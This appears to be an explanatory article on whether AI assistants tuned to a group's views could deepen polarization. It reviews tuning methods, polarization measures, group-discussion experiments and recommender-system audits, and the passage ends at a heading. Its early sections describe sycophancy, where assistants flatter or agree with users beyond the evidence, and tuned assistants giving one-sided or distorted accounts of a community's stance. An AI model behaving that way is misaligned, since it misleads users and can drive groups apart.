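# Could community-tuned AI assistants deepen polarization between social groups?

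## What community-tuned assistants and polarization are

A community-tuned assistant is an AI assistant whose answers follow the norms or views of a particular group. Suppose two American neighbours ask their assistants whether their state should require a permit to buy a handgun. One belongs to a shooting club and uses an assistant the club set up for its members. The other volunteers for a campaign for stricter gun laws and has discussed that work with a commercial assistant for a year. The club member reads that permits cost money, cause delays and fall hardest on people who obey the law. The campaigner reads about suicides and impulsive purchases. Each answer ends by calling the reader's worry reasonable. Every sentence in both answers may be accurate, and neither neighbour can tell that the other read something different. An untuned assistant, meaning a general-purpose one that answers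 without information about the user's group, would probably have given both neighbours both sets of considerations.

Whether community-tuned assistants deepen polarization between social groups depends partly on what polarization means. Researchers use the word for several different things, and an assistant could increase one of them while reducing another.

### How an assistant comes to be tuned

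Most assistants run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next likely word, and that writes its answers one predicted word at a time. Such a model has no stable political identity or loyalty to an in-group, as *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) points out. Tuning makes its answers sound as if it had them, and can be done in three ways.

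The most thorough way to tune an assistant to a community is through training. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as a church's sermons or a party's speeches. Developers can also train a model on a community's ratings. In learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If all the raters come from one community, the model drifts towards what that community likes to read.

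Standing instructions are much cheaper. They are text placed before every conversation, such as an instruction to answer as a member of a certain congregation would. They don't change the model itself, and anyone who can write a paragraph can write them. The shooting club probably used standing instructions.

The campaigner's assistant became tuned through memory. Many assistants keep notes on past conversations and use them in later ones, so a remark about a union meeting or a mosque can affect an answer weeks later. Such a remark is an identity cue, which is information in a prompt or in memory that indicates which group the user belongs to. Memory is the hardest of these routes to notice from outside because nobody has to decide to give the user a tuned assistant.

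Tuning overlaps with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the evidence warrants. Human feedback is one likely cause of sycophancy, since people tend to rate agreement highly, and *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* describes agreement and affirmation as behaviours that training systematically reinforces. But an untuned assistant may also flatter a user who has just voiced an opinion, whatever that user's group. And a tuned assistant may correct a member who strays from the community's norm, which is not sycophancy but could still affect polarization considerably.

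### Movement within a group and distance between groups

In social psychology, group polarization means that members of a group who lean the same way tend to move further in that direction after discussing an issue. The legal scholar Sunstein (1999) stresses in *The Law of Group Polarization* that the term does not refer to differences among groups, but adds in a footnote that those differences can become large when separate groups move in different directions. Polarization between groups, the growth in distance or hostility between them, is therefore a separate phenomenon that group polarization can produce.

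Put support for handgun permits on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as the neutral point. If the shooting club averages 4 and the campaign 6, and each moves one point in the direction it already leans, the averages become 3 and 7 and the gap doubles from 2 to 4. Two groups that both favour permits, at 6 and 8, can each move a point as well. They arrive at 7 and 9, more extreme than before and exactly as far apart. Group polarization widens a gap only when the groups start on opposite sides or move by different amounts, and in the latter case the milder group may simply catch up. (It may also fall behind: Sunstein, summarizing early experiments on risk-taking, reports larger shifts in groups whose starting positions were more extreme.)

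Real groups do sometimes grow further apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie brought together residents of liberal Boulder and, separately, of conservative Colorado Springs, and discussion within each city widened the division between them. Evidence that an assistant makes its users more extreme doesn't show whether they have grown apart from another group unless that group has also been measured.

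### Positions and feelings

Ideological polarization is the distance between two groups' positions on issues. Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own group and towards the other. Surveys often measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 85 and the opposing party 25 has a difference of 60. According to *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of the field, there is still significant uncertainty about how best to measure it after nearly 15 years of scholarship.

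Studies can find different effects on ideological and affective polarization. *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* (2020) reviews apparently contradictory results and suggests that contact with opposing views online may moderate people's opinions while making the other side feel more distant. In one experiment it covers, by Allcott and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized in their policy views, but their affective polarization did not change significantly. The title of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* describes a different split for language models, with positions moving apart and hostility easing.

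Ideological polarization is also usually less worrying than affective polarization. Some ideological distance gives voters a real choice, while few people defend affective polarization. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association even complained that the American parties differed too little. If the neighbours' assistants left them further apart on permits but no less friendly, many people would regard that as ordinary politics.

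Both definitions can apply to groups other than political parties. Mehlhaff notes in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* that the same concept of ideological polarization could apply to groups defined by race or income, and it could be calculated the same way for religious or national groups. The findings are harder to generalize because most of the evidence concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States. A result about them is only a reason to look for something similar between, say, two religious communities.

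### One change, opposite verdicts

Even on a single issue, whether polarization appears to have increased can depend on how it is measured. Suppose the club and the campaign from the earlier example are equal in size, with average positions of 4 and 6. Within each group, the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of members from their own group's average, is 2. It then falls to 1 in both groups as members move closer to their own group's average, while the averages stay the same.

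The total variance of opinion is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. The variance within groups is the square of each group's standard deviation, so it falls from 4 to 1. The variance between groups is the squared distance of each group's average from the overall average of 5, and it stays at 1. The last row of the table assumes that opinions in each group follow a bell curve.

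| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the averages | 2 | 2 |
| Total variance | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Distance in units of within-group spread | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| Share of variance that lies between groups | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Members of each group on the other side of 5 | about 31% | about 16% |

A researcher who compares the averages reports no change in polarization, and one who measures total variance reports that it has fallen by more than half. But the gap between the groups has doubled relative to the spread within each group, and half as many people now hold the other side's view of permits.

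*A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization* (Mehlhaff, 2023) proposes a coefficient based on the same idea as the share in the fourth row, dividing the variance between groups by the total variance. In Mehlhaff's simulated example, the averages hardly moved and the variance fell from about 8.3 to 4.3, while his coefficient rose from 0.50 to 0.94. He also calculated several measures of polarization in the US House of Representatives from legislators' positions on two dimensions, and compared them with how often members voted with their party. His coefficient had a correlation of 0.95 with party unity, while variance had a correlation of −0.83. In the Senate, however, the correlation between his coefficient and party unity was only 0.09. Of the 322 articles on polarization he found in eight political science journals, 57 per cent relied on differences between averages and 14 per cent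 on variance, neither of which would have increased in the example above.

Nobody in the example has become more extreme on average, so one could fairly object that calling the result polarization stretches the word. Morris Fiorina and colleagues made a similar argument about the United States. They accepted that the distance between the parties' averages had grown but thought it unimportant, because most of the growth came from people bringing their opinions and their party into line. One reply is that a unanimous group lacks the members with differing opinions who might move towards common ground with outsiders, as Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Understanding Polarization*. Mehlhaff adds that people notice when their own group becomes more uniform, identify with it more strongly, and tend to exaggerate how uniform the other group is.

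An assistant that gives thousands of members the same account of what their community believes might move dissenters toward the community's average view without changing that average. Total variance in opinion would then fall, and a study that used it to measure polarization would find that polarization had decreased.

No single measure fully captures polarization. Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine senses of the term and show that, for any two of them, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. *SimPol* (2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, therefore treats such measures as complementary diagnostics. The measures agree at the extremes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that most researchers would call a population maximally polarized if it consisted of two equal and internally unanimous groups at opposite ends of the scale. The measures disagree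 at intermediate levels, where any effect of assistants is likely to fall. The choice of measure can also determine what a theoretical model appears to predict. In the standard models of opinion change that *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) analyses, measures based on variance always shrink to zero, while measures based on groups settle at a value that depends on who is connected to whom.

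### From a tailored answer to a divided society

For community-tuned assistants to drive groups apart, several things have to happen in sequence.

For community-tuned assistants to deepen polarization, their answers must first differ in substance between groups. Giving the club member and the campaigner the same facts in different vocabulary would have little effect. An identity cue matters if it changes an answer's partisan slant (how far it favours one political side) or what the answer leaves out.

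Those answers must then change what users think. Research on discussion gives some reason to expect this. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (Sunstein, 2002) gives three explanations for group polarization: people hear a one-sided pool of arguments, they adjust their views to how they want others to see them, and they grow more confident when others agree. An assistant can supply one-sided arguments and agreement, but it is less clear that people adjust their views to impress one. A private conversation is also not a group discussion, so the analogy needs testing.

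The number of users matters as much as the size of the effect on each user, so a large effect in a laboratory study can be small across a whole town. If a fifth of each group uses a tuned assistant, and each user moves half a point away from the other group, each group's average moves by a tenth of a point and a gap of 2 points becomes 2.2.

The next link is how users' actions affect other people. Users argue with neighbours, post, vote, and increasingly send messages that an assistant drafted. The effect on polarization could reverse at this step. For example, an assistant might strengthen the campaigner's convictions but also remove the insult from the campaigner's letter to the club. The two groups could then disagree more about permits but get along better.

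Finally, users influence the assistants by rating answers and choosing products, and some developers already build chatbots for one political side. Sorting, the tendency of members of different groups to choose different assistants, sources or companions, would give each assistant a more uniform set of users. Training on each community's ratings separately would make the assistants more different. Pooled feedback, which combines ratings from all groups before training, would tend to keep them similar, though possibly by favoring the preferences of the largest group. The earlier links can do damage without this influence from users, but it determines whether the differences between assistants stay fixed or grow.

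### Compared with what

The measured effect of a tuned assistant depends on what it is compared with, and there are at least three possible comparisons. Suppose the gap between two groups starts at 2.0. A year later it is 3.0 among people who used tuned assistants, 2.4 among those who used an untuned one, 2.6 among those who used none, and 3.3 among those who spent the same hours with partisan news. These numbers are invented but plausible. They would support the claims that tuning polarizes (3.0 against 2.4), that untuned assistants moderate (2.4 against 2.6), and that a tuned assistant is better than what some people would otherwise consume (3.0 against 3.3). A simple before-and-after comparison would show only that the gap grew in all four cases, including among people who used no assistant.

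A developer deciding whether to offer tuning needs to compare a tuned assistant with an untuned one, which isolates the effect of tuning. Comparing it with no assistant tests the effect of the technology as a whole. People without an assistant still form opinions by searching, scrolling and asking their friends, and many of these sources are less one-sided than their reputation suggests. *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* describes a study of 10.1 million American Facebook users, which found that around 30 per cent of the political news stories in their feeds cut across their own ideology. If a tuned assistant replaces a feed like that, its user may encounter opposing views less often than before, but if it replaces a partisan channel, the user may see no fewer of them.

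The right alternative to compare a community-tuned assistant with can also differ between the two neighbours. The campaigner might willingly switch to an untuned assistant. But if the club member distrusts untuned assistants and would never use one, the realistic comparison is with the club's newsletter.

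## What happens to opinions when like-minded people talk

The worry that community-tuned assistants will push groups apart draws heavily on experiments with human discussion groups. Since the 1960s, psychologists have often found group polarization in these experiments. Whether and how far opinions shift depends on who takes part and what the organizers ask them to do.

### The founding experiments

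In 1969 the social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students how far they agreed with statements about President de Gaulle. Each student first answered alone on a scale from −3 to +3. Small groups then discussed the statements and agreed on a joint answer to each, and afterwards each student answered alone again. A second experiment repeated the procedure with statements about Americans. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that the students' average view of de Gaulle rose from a mildly favourable 0.90 to 1.18 in the joint answers, while their average view of Americans fell from a mildly unfavourable −0.61 to −1.09. The shift persisted in the final private answers, so the students had not merely gone along with their group in public.

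The students as a whole leaned one way on each topic, so these experiments could show group polarization but not polarization between groups. David Myers and George Bishop came closer to showing polarization between groups in 1970. They sorted American high-school students by racial prejudice and had the more and the less prejudiced discuss race relations separately, without asking them to agree on anything. On a scale from −9 (most prejudiced) to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from about −1.1 to −3.0 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.9 to 3.4. The gap between them grew from roughly 4 points to 6.4, and about four fifths of that growth came from the more prejudiced groups.

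Myers and Bishop also had a control condition, which Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiments lacked. People in that condition gave their ratings twice without a discussion in between, and they did not shift. But both pairs of researchers took their final measurements soon after the discussions ended, and a shift that fades overnight would matter much less than one that lasts until an election.

A group's average can also become more extreme without any member doing so. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, whose average is 1.5. If the dissenter moves to 0, the average rises to 2.0, even though the members are now closer to neutral overall. Lamm and colleagues thought this explained much of the early evidence, especially because most experimenters had told their groups to reach a consensus. But it does not explain the results of a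 second experiment, from 1971, in which Myers and Bishop dropped the consensus requirement, chose only issues on which participants already leaned clearly one way, and found that individuals became more extreme too.

### Why talking moves people further

According to persuasive-arguments theory, a person's position reflects the balance of the arguments they can call to mind, which are few and mostly favour one side. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments that only one member knows will support the side the group already leans towards, so sharing them moves everyone further in that direction.

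Suppose three members of the shooting club each know two arguments for the club's view of handgun permits and one against it. The arguments in favour are all different, but the argument against is the same for all three. Once they have shared their arguments, each member knows six for the club's view and still one against. The share in favour has risen from 67 to 86 per cent without anyone lying or applying pressure.

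The result depends on how the arguments are spread among the members. The table shows variations of the example. The last row adds three campaigners for stricter gun laws, who each know two different arguments against the club's view and the same one for it.

| Who talks | What each person knows beforehand | What each knows afterwards | Share favouring the club's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three club members | Two different arguments for, the same one against | 6 for, 1 against | 67% → 86% |
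| Three club members | The same two for, the same one against | 2 for, 1 against | 67% → 67% |
| Three club members | Two different arguments for, a different one against | 6 for, 3 against | 67% → 67% |
| Three club members and three campaigners | Club members as in the first row, campaigners the reverse | 7 for, 7 against | 67% and 33% → 50% |

Opinions don't shift when members have all read the same newsletter, because they have no new arguments to offer each other, or when each member has thought of a different objection. The arithmetic assumes that all arguments are equally strong and that people voice every one they know. They probably hold some objections back, since a friendly audience rewards the arguments it likes. Myers and Bishop counted the arguments in their 1971 experiment and found that 76 per cent favoured the side most participants had leaned to at the start. Opinions shifted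 more when the discussion was more lopsided.

According to social-comparison theory, opinions can shift even when nobody hears a new argument. People want to see themselves, and to be seen by others, as holding their group's values at least as firmly as the average member does, but before a discussion they can only guess where that average lies. For example, a club member might be at 3 on the permit scale, where 0 means complete opposition, and believe the club averages 4. If the conversation reveals that the average is really 3, this member no longer stands out as committed and may move to 2.5. When several members do the same, the club's average moves closer to complete opposition.

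The two theories make opposite predictions about a group that contains two opposing camps. Discussion should drive the camps apart if people mainly want to look like good members of their own camp, but bring them together if people are persuaded by arguments they had not heard before. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments that created such camps among 455 undergraduates, and the camps converged strongly. The usual group polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments.

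*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* went further and claimed that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. It replied to the psychologists Sanders and Baron, who held that comparison motivates people to shift their opinions and that arguments only make the shift easier. In 1986, Daniel Isenberg tried to settle the dispute by reviewing the studies published between 1974 and 1982. He concluded that both processes operate, usually together, and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. That is still the usual reading, though *Meta-analysis*, a recent article on method, uses the dispute over group norms and information as its example of an unanswered question.

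Repetition itself also seems to make opinions more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

An opposing group may influence a discussion even when none of its members is present. In a 1969 experiment by Willem Doise, which Lamm and colleagues review, students discussed their own school. Their joint answers shifted further when they also had to estimate what students at a rival school thought of them. This evidence is weak because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance and did not appear in the students' private answers. But Hogg, Turner and Davidson later found a similar effect. Groups that were told about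 outsiders with a different attitude to risk moved away from the outsiders' position, apparently because the contrast changed their idea of what a typical member of their own group would think.

### Like-minded groups against mixed ones

In the Colorado experiment, conducted outside the classroom, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie recruited 63 citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs, screened out people who did not fit their city's political reputation, and formed small groups within each city. The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach agreement on each. Participants privately recorded their opinions before and after the discussions. Boulder moved left and Colorado Springs moved right on all three issues. Opinions within the groups also became more uniform, so the gap between the cities grew even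 faster relative to the spread within each group.

This design had no mixed groups and no participants who answered the questions twice without any discussion, so it can't separate the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of talking at all. The researchers also did not check weeks later whether the new opinions had lasted.

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, compared like-minded groups with mixed ones. They recruited 724 supporters of the Labour and Conservative parties in England and held 86 discussions over Zoom. They randomly assigned participants to groups of six to eight. About half of the groups contained supporters of only one party, and the others had equal numbers from each. Participants watched a five-minute video about a government plan to tighten the asylum rules and then discussed it for half an hour. A facilitator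 asked everyone for an opening view and otherwise interfered as little as possible.

The parties were already far apart on the plan, with Conservatives averaging 7.8 and Labour supporters 2.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of support. Even so, after discussion the gap was more than a point wider among people from the like-minded groups than among people from the mixed ones. Affective polarization, measured with feeling thermometers, was about 5 points higher after like-minded discussion, or a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

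The 5-point difference arose because affective polarization rose by about 2 points in the like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 in the mixed groups. Most of the difference therefore came from people warming to the other side after meeting it. A tuned assistant that replaces arguments with neighbours could leave its user more hostile than those arguments would have, even if the assistant adds no hostility.

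The evidence on feelings is weaker than the evidence on policy. The effect on feelings was consistent only among Labour supporters, and among Conservatives the effect on thermometer ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. Hobolt and colleagues tentatively suggest that supporters of a party in opposition have more reason to disparage the other side. The experiment also covered only one issue and measured effects immediately after the discussion. Its participants were better educated than the general population and two to three times as likely to discuss politics regularly with friends.

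The experiment helps put the survey evidence in proportion. In a British survey that the same researchers designed in 2021, party supporters who thought almost all their friends voted as they did scored over 20 points higher on affective polarization than those whose friends were evenly split. Half an hour among like-minded strangers cannot reproduce years of friendship. But some of the 20-point gap surely reflects people choosing friends who share their dislikes, and random assignment removes that effect.

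Newer experiments have found the same contrast for opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants' average distance from the neutral point, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during discussion in one-sided groups, about a third of the remaining distance to the maximum. In two-sided groups it rose from 1.92 to 1.96, which could easily be chance. Some participants did an AI-guided self-reflection exercise, but it did not reliably prevent this increase in one-sided groups. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* found that opinions became more extreme after discussions that began in agreement and less extreme, by about the same amount, after discussions that began in disagreement.

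Simulations are a poor substitute for such experiments so far. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used language models as participants in a discussion based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's. The average shift across 24 versions of the set-up was close to zero, at −0.09 scale points, and the differences between versions were far larger. Prompting the simulated participants to express their values made them talk more but did not make them polarize. A simulated society of this kind could therefore fail to reproduce an effect that human groups have shown for more than fifty years.

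### Discussions that did not polarize

A large body of evidence seems to point the other way. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens and then bring them together to talk, often for a weekend. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues with a moderator in randomly composed groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they confidentially answer the same survey questions again.

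Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, pooled 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants, most of them in Britain and the United States. For each of 2,601 group-issue pairs, they checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the nearer end of the scale. It had done so in 45.4 per cent of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement was −0.022, a small shift towards the middle. Individual opinions typically changed by about 0.2, so the average was not small simply because participants had kept their original opinions.

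This is weaker evidence against group polarization than the number of cases suggests. Random assignment puts people from both sides into most groups, so many of the 2,601 pairs probably began near the middle, without a clear like-minded majority. Part of the small shift towards the middle could also have happened without discussion, because a group that leans one way partly by chance in the first survey will tend to lean a little less in the second. Luskin and colleagues themselves expect ordinary conversation to polarize people, since they mostly talk to others like themselves and seldom weigh both sides.

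Participants in "America in One Room", a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019, discussed the issues that divide Americans most. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared the 526 registered voters who attended with 844 who only answered the questionnaires. Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals discussed. The table shows average support for four of these 26, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after the weekend.

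| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep legal protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

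On the three immigration proposals, the gap shrank because Republicans moved far towards the Democrats. The Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned, which, within a single party, fits the pattern of group polarization. On the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Affective polarization fell considerably over the weekend, and the people who had stayed at home hardly changed their views on the issues. But every discussion group in Dallas was mixed, so the event can't show how Republicans or Democrats would have reacted to the same briefings among themselves.

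The format works against both mechanisms that drive group polarization. Briefings and moderators bring out arguments on each side, so participants hear a less lopsided set of them. Moderators take no votes or shows of hands, and participants give their final opinions in private, so they have less to compare themselves with and less reason to impress anyone. Luskin and colleagues add that participants, unlike most of the early laboratory groups, don't have to reach a joint decision.

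The evidence is less clear about which of these features matters most. In the British experiment, mixed groups became less hostile even without balanced briefings or strict rules, so mixed membership has some effect on its own. Rules may also work without mixed membership. Hobolt and colleagues cite experiments in which even like-minded groups moderated their opinions when the organizers insisted on respect and openness to other views. Balanced information alone appears to have little effect. According to Fishkin and colleagues, when researchers have tested the parts of a Deliberative Poll separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

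*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports a different kind of exception. The researchers asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the parties tend to answer differently. Participants estimated a number, saw the estimates of others in a network of only their own party, and could then revise. Both parties' estimates became more accurate, and the difference between the parties shrank. People whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise more, which moved each party's average towards the correct figure and so towards the other party's.

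These groups were like-minded and had no moderator or briefing, but the questions had correct answers, the researchers paid for accuracy, and participants exchanged numbers instead of arguments. Nobody could win approval by being more committed than the rest. Whether a state should require handgun permits has no correct answer, although many claims about permits are either true or false. The same club might therefore move closer to its opponents on how many gun deaths are suicides but further from them on what the law should be.

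### When the partner is an assistant

The persuasive-arguments mechanism also applies directly to assistants. If a club member starts with two arguments for the club's view and one against, a single answer containing four new arguments in favour would leave them with six for and one against, the same balance that the conversation among three people produced. If the assistant instead offered four new arguments on each side, the member would have six for and five against, and the share in favour would fall from 67 to 55 per cent. Experiments also suggest that affirming chatbots have their effect mainly by presenting one-sided facts.

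A human group runs out of arguments when its members have said what they know, but an assistant can draw on far more. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), an AI participant widened the range of arguments even when the researchers had disclosed that it was an AI. A one-sided assistant should have the most effect on issues that are new to the user, such as a local planning dispute, and less on issues where the user already knows the arguments. If information by itself changed few minds at Deliberative Polls, a balanced assistant's summary of both sides may change few minds too, unless the exchange makes users weigh the arguments as a discussion would.

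The effect of repeated expression could also carry over to conversations with AI assistants. Someone who explains the same opinion to an assistant every few days, and reads it back each time in better prose, is in much the same position as the members of Brauer and colleagues' groups who heard others use their arguments. But the original experiments involved human listeners, and people may care less about how they come across to software.

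Social comparison requires knowing what other members think. An assistant that simply agrees with the club member doesn't provide that knowledge. It would have to tell users where their community stands, for instance that most members regard permits as the first step towards confiscation. Chatbots can speak for a group. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one. Polarization fell when the chatbot disagreed with users on behalf of their own party or agreed with them on behalf of the opposing party. Both responses defied users' expectations, which a community-tuned assistant would normally meet.

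Much then depends on whether the assistant describes the community accurately. Suppose the club averages 4 on the permit scale, with members ranging from 1 to 7, but the assistant describes the club's position as if it were a 2. Members who want to fit in will move towards 2. In a meeting, a member at 6 might speak up and correct the impression, but if members each talk to the assistant privately, that member would probably conclude that nobody else in the club shares their view.

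## What tests of recommender systems found

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or search results each user sees. In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the isolation that personalized ranking might produce. *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, by Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues, distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers, which people can also create for themselves by choosing only sources they agree with.

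Researchers have tested this worry with audits and experiments. An audit records what a system shows to whom. An experiment changes what some people see, leaves others alone, and compares the two groups afterwards. Suppose an audit found that nine in ten posts about guns in the club member's feed opposed permits. The member might have chosen to follow those accounts, might scroll past their posts, or might have agreed with them all along, so the audit would not show that the feed had changed the member's mind. An experiment could show such an effect, but only for the change the researchers made.

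### Facebook in 2020 and Twitter in 2017

The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook during the 2020 American presidential election. Academics ran it with researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 users who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups far down the feeds of a randomly selected half of them. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group.

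Surveys after the election found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and even an effect of that size would move a person only from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. But posts from the other side rose by only 7 percentage points, while posts from sources with no clear leaning rose by 10. Users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that still reached them.

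Three years earlier, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reported an experiment that offered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and media on the other side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which could easily be chance. The estimated shift was 0.60 points among Republicans who could answer every question about the account's posts, but only 53 people could.

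Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. The opposing arguments may have provoked Republicans, but so may seeing more political content of any kind, or hearing from prominent and unusually partisan people. By contrast, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarization. Both results could be right, because that experiment used news outlets and measured feelings, whereas Bail and colleagues also included politicians and measured positions on issues.

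### What the systems show to whom

Many audits use automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. Researchers give each new account a history by having it watch or follow material from one political side, then record what the platform recommends and classify the recommendations by slant. If the accounts differ only in their history, any systematic difference in their recommendations is the platform's response to that history.

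In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. Afterwards, the first video on the homepage matched the account's position 58 per cent of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5 per cent of the time for very-right ones. Some recommendations still came from the opposite side.

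The accounts also followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions through 20 further videos, to test the popular idea of a rabbit hole in which each video is more extreme than the last. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant of same-side videos changed only slightly, from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied at most 2.5 per cent of recommendations, but over 32 per cent of accounts encountered them.

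Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 TikTok accounts over 27 weeks for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one party's side and then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party more than twice as often as Republican accounts did. The researchers could classify only videos with transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations, and could not tell whether the skew came from TikTok's ranking rules or from the supply of videos.

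Other audits found slants in different directions. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* bases that finding on 360 accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used 120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations beyond the users' own networks. An audit's result therefore applies only to the platform and period it studied.

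The results also depend on how researchers train the accounts. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos did not produce meaningful political personalization. An audit may therefore find no difference between accounts only because it gave the platform too weak a signal. Automated accounts also have no tastes of their own, so they cannot show how a real person's choices and the platform's recommendations influence each other.

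Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking real users to donate their data, usually through a browser extension that copies what a platform shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking favoured tweets the user was likely to react to or linger on. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

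The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the newest tweets, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Users said the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Yet they wanted to see these tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological set. The design separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom users follow, which the automated accounts could not do. But it measured reactions to single tweets right after users read them, not lasting changes in attitude, and Milli and colleagues say the reactions may not persist.

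The researchers also simulated a feed of tweets that users said they wanted. It was less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so few civil tweets from opponents were available. A community-tuned assistant that gave its users the political answers they asked for might similarly show them fewer opposing views and fewer attacks on their own side, without reducing attacks on the other side.

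The results may differ for groups other than political parties. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

Search engines give less cause for concern. Ross Arguedas and colleagues conclude that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more diverse news, and they estimate that 6 to 8 per cent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. The figure for the United States is above 10 per cent. *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* describes a study of 50,000 people's browsing histories, which found that search and social media made the audiences of news sites more segregated overall but exposed individuals to more opposing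 views than going directly to news sites did. A small group of strong partisans did most of the partisan reading.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

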